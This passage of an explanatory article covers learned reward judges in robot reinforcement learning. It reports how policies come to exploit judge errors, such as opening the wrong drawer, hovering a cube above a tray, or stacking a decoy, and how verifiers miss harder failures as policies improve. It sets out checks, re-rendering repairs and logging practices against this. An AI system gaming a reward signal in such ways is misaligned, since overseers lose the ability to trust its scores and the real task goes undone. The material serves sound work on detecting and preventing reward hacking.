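| Stacking, decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when compared with training on the ground truth. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training and the two marked with an asterisk afterwards. In the fifth row, the ground-truth reward produced the same small rise.

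The size of the gap doesn't predict how much harm the reward does. Robometer's combined scores had a gap of only 0.07 but did about as much harm as its success score, which had a gap of 0.29. Different rewards use different scales, so even a small gap deserves attention.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label videos of the check's attempts by hand. On the real robot's videos, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so it would have failed the check there too.

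The evidence is strong for this kind of failure, but it comes from two tasks and one research group. Someone also has to name the failure in advance, and the starting policy has to commit it often enough to measure. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 512 attempts. Designers should therefore add a few staged examples of any dangerous failure, such as dropping a glass, and see how the judge scores them.

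### Re-rendering the scene

A wrong-object failure scores well because moving the wrong object looks like progress. Luo and colleagues' repair removes that evidence from the pictures.

After each simulated attempt, a program goes back to the eight moments that would be shown to Robometer. At each one, it leaves the robot and the middle drawer where they were but puts the other drawers back in their starting positions. It then renders new pictures and sends them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures show the robot pulling but the upper drawer still closed.

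In the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on the new scores did about as well as those trained on the ground truth, with 14.1 points more successes and 1.9 points more wrong-object failures. In stacking, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the drawer policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

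The method needs a simulator because a real camera can't photograph the scene as it would have looked if the upper drawer had never moved. It doesn't need outcome labels or further training of the reward model, but it does require identifying the objects named in the instruction. Resetting the other objects hides side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer would get the full reward, so a designer who cares about the vase needs to add a separate penalty.

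### Simpler repairs

Luo and colleagues also tried or examined several easier corrections:

- *Training less.* In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training and kept rising, to 3.8 points at the end. Successes rose from 1.1 to 8.4 points above the start over the same period. Stopping early therefore gives up much of the benefit along with the harm.
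- *Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.* The idea was to score each attempt for "open the middle drawer" and subtract its score for "open the top drawer". But naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one, so the difference was lower for successes than for wrong-object failures. Its AUROC was only 0.19.
- *Giving no reward if another object moved.* Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.
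- *Rendering the pictures again without resetting the objects.* Wrong-object failures still increased, which shows that the reset made the difference.

In the second drawer study, a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not measurably change the result. The classifier's training data included failures by policies that had already trained on learned rewards. That range of failures may explain why it did better than the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on ten successful demonstrations.

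### Better policies can leave harder failures

A judge that passes the check before training may not work as well later, because the policy's failures change. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated arm that had to put a cube in a tray. A common failure was a *hover*, in which the arm held the cube above the tray floor without letting go. Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model, judged each attempt from one picture taken by a low camera in front of the tray.

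Guan and colleagues trained the policy only on successes that the simulator confirmed, so that the judge's errors would not affect it. They recorded the judge's answers only for comparison. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

| Measure | Without training | After training on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
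| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The last row is roughly the product of the two above it. The system made far fewer undetected errors, but the judge missed a larger share of the errors that remained.

The judge had not changed. The camera could see the gap beneath the cube when the arm held it above the tray's rim, but the rim hid the gap when the cube was lower. Training removed most hovers of both kinds, but the share of hovers that were below the rim rose from 31.3% to 52.6%. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

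An ordinary test set did not reveal this weakness. Guan and colleagues' original hovers were all above the rim, and the judge rejected every one seen from this camera. Test sets should therefore include failures that are close to success, such as a drawer open 50 mm instead of 54. Testing other camera views also helps. The judge rejected all 160 hovers below the rim when the camera was directly above the tray, but accepted all of them when the view was oblique.

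The size of the effect may be specific to this experiment. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable numbers, and it used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release the cube lower also lowered its hovers. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, had already raised the share of accepted hovers to 41.4%. Guan and colleagues have not confirmed the effect with a neural-network policy.

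Checks on language models have shown a similar change. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### The same number of errors, with and without a pattern

Guan and colleagues also let judges choose which attempts the policy learned from. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B tended to accept a cube lying on the table behind the tray, because the cube could look as if it were inside when seen from the front. After training on the attempts this judge accepted, the robot left the cube behind the tray 15.4% of the time and succeeded 75.8% of the time.

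In a comparison run, a program counted the judge's correct and false acceptances in each round, then randomly chose as many true successes and as many true failures to accept. The cube ended up behind the tray only 1.2% of the time, and success reached 92.8%. This is unusually direct evidence that bias can do more harm than the same amount of noise, although the number of errors could differ between the two runs after the first round. The pattern of errors made a clear difference in four of eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the results were uncertain in the other four.

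In an earlier version of this experiment, adding a second camera view raised final success from 75.6% to 94.0%. Whenever the judge accepted an attempt, the program queried it again with a view from another angle. Using a stricter threshold was less reliable. In one stacking test, the judge then accepted only about a third of real successes, and final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

### What to log during training

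The judge's average reward is worth recording, but it may rise because of real progress or because of errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small simulated example in which a policy's acceptance rate kept rising while its correctness eventually fell. It also found that checking a larger share of the possible errors reduced the final rate of reward hacking.

A designer therefore needs some trusted labels, from a simulator, a sensor or a person. They don't have to cover every training attempt. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and concluded that judgements become less trustworthy as they become cheaper and more frequent. A sensible arrangement is to train on the cheap judge and use the expensive one on a sample at regular checkpoints. For that sample, the log should contain:

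- *The number of attempts with each outcome.* Use the same starting conditions each time, and count wrong-object failures separately. Record side effects in successful attempts too.
- *The judge's average score for each outcome and overall.* These are the figures needed to repeat the four-step check.
- *Accepted failures as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures.* The first shows how often an error gets through, and the second how well the judge detects the errors that are left. Record the counts as well, since a percentage of four failures means little.
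- *The share of newly accepted attempts that are false.* This isolates what training has just taught the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a similar figure for language models that answer medical and science questions. In the second drawer study, if a judge had newly accepted all 302 successes and 189 wrong-object failures, 38% of its new acceptances would have been false.

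When a judge gives rewards throughout an attempt, the sample should also include attempts where progress is lost, such as when a drawer slides shut. Liang and colleagues found that on these and unfinished attempts, scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators they tested mostly tracked elapsed time rather than progress.

As the policy improves, its failures become rarer, so finding them takes a larger random sample. Guan and colleagues' trained policy produced 175 hovers in 10,000 attempts, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. Labeling mainly the attempts that the judge accepted is more efficient, since these contain all the false positives. Even then, finding no errors among 100 accepted attempts is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

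### When to recheck the judge

The four-step check should be repeated during training, using the current policy instead of the starting one. In the illustration with β = 0.5, the average reward for all attempts rises from 0.32 to about 0.42. Wrong-object failures still score 0.61, above this average, so further training would make them even more common. A good time to repeat the check is when the average reward has risen noticeably or one kind of failure has become more frequent.

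The judge also needs to be checked again after any change to the camera, the objects, their positions or the instruction. Swapping two cubes turned a harmless reward into one that raised decoy stacks to 69%. Changing the prompt can matter as much. When Liang and colleagues questioned one model in two ways about changes during a video, its answers agreed only about two thirds of the time.

If the judge fails and is retrained on the policy's latest attempts, those attempts can lack failures that the judge still needs to recognise. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns that once a policy has mastered part of a task, its new attempts no longer test the judge on that part. For example, if a robot has stopped opening the wrong drawer, a judge retrained only on its latest attempts sees no examples of that mistake and may lose the ability to detect it. The designer should keep old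 failures and include them in every update to the judge.

The new labels also have to come from a source other than the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) updated an image generator's judge five times on labels the judge had produced itself. Each update briefly brought the judge's scores closer to those of independent judges, but the highest correlation reached in each round fell from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the last.

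Updates based on true outcomes have worked better. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a reward model to estimate the chance that an attempt would eventually succeed. Between rounds of training, they updated it with the robot's new attempts, each labelled as a success or failure. On two real tasks, the final policies succeeded 8 to 12 percentage points more often than policies trained with a fixed version of the model.

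Once the judge has changed, old and new scores are no longer comparable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes PEBBLE, a method that rescores all stored attempts after every update to the judge, so the policy learns from only one standard at a time. A designer who does the same should also rescore the attempts in the log, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the policy.
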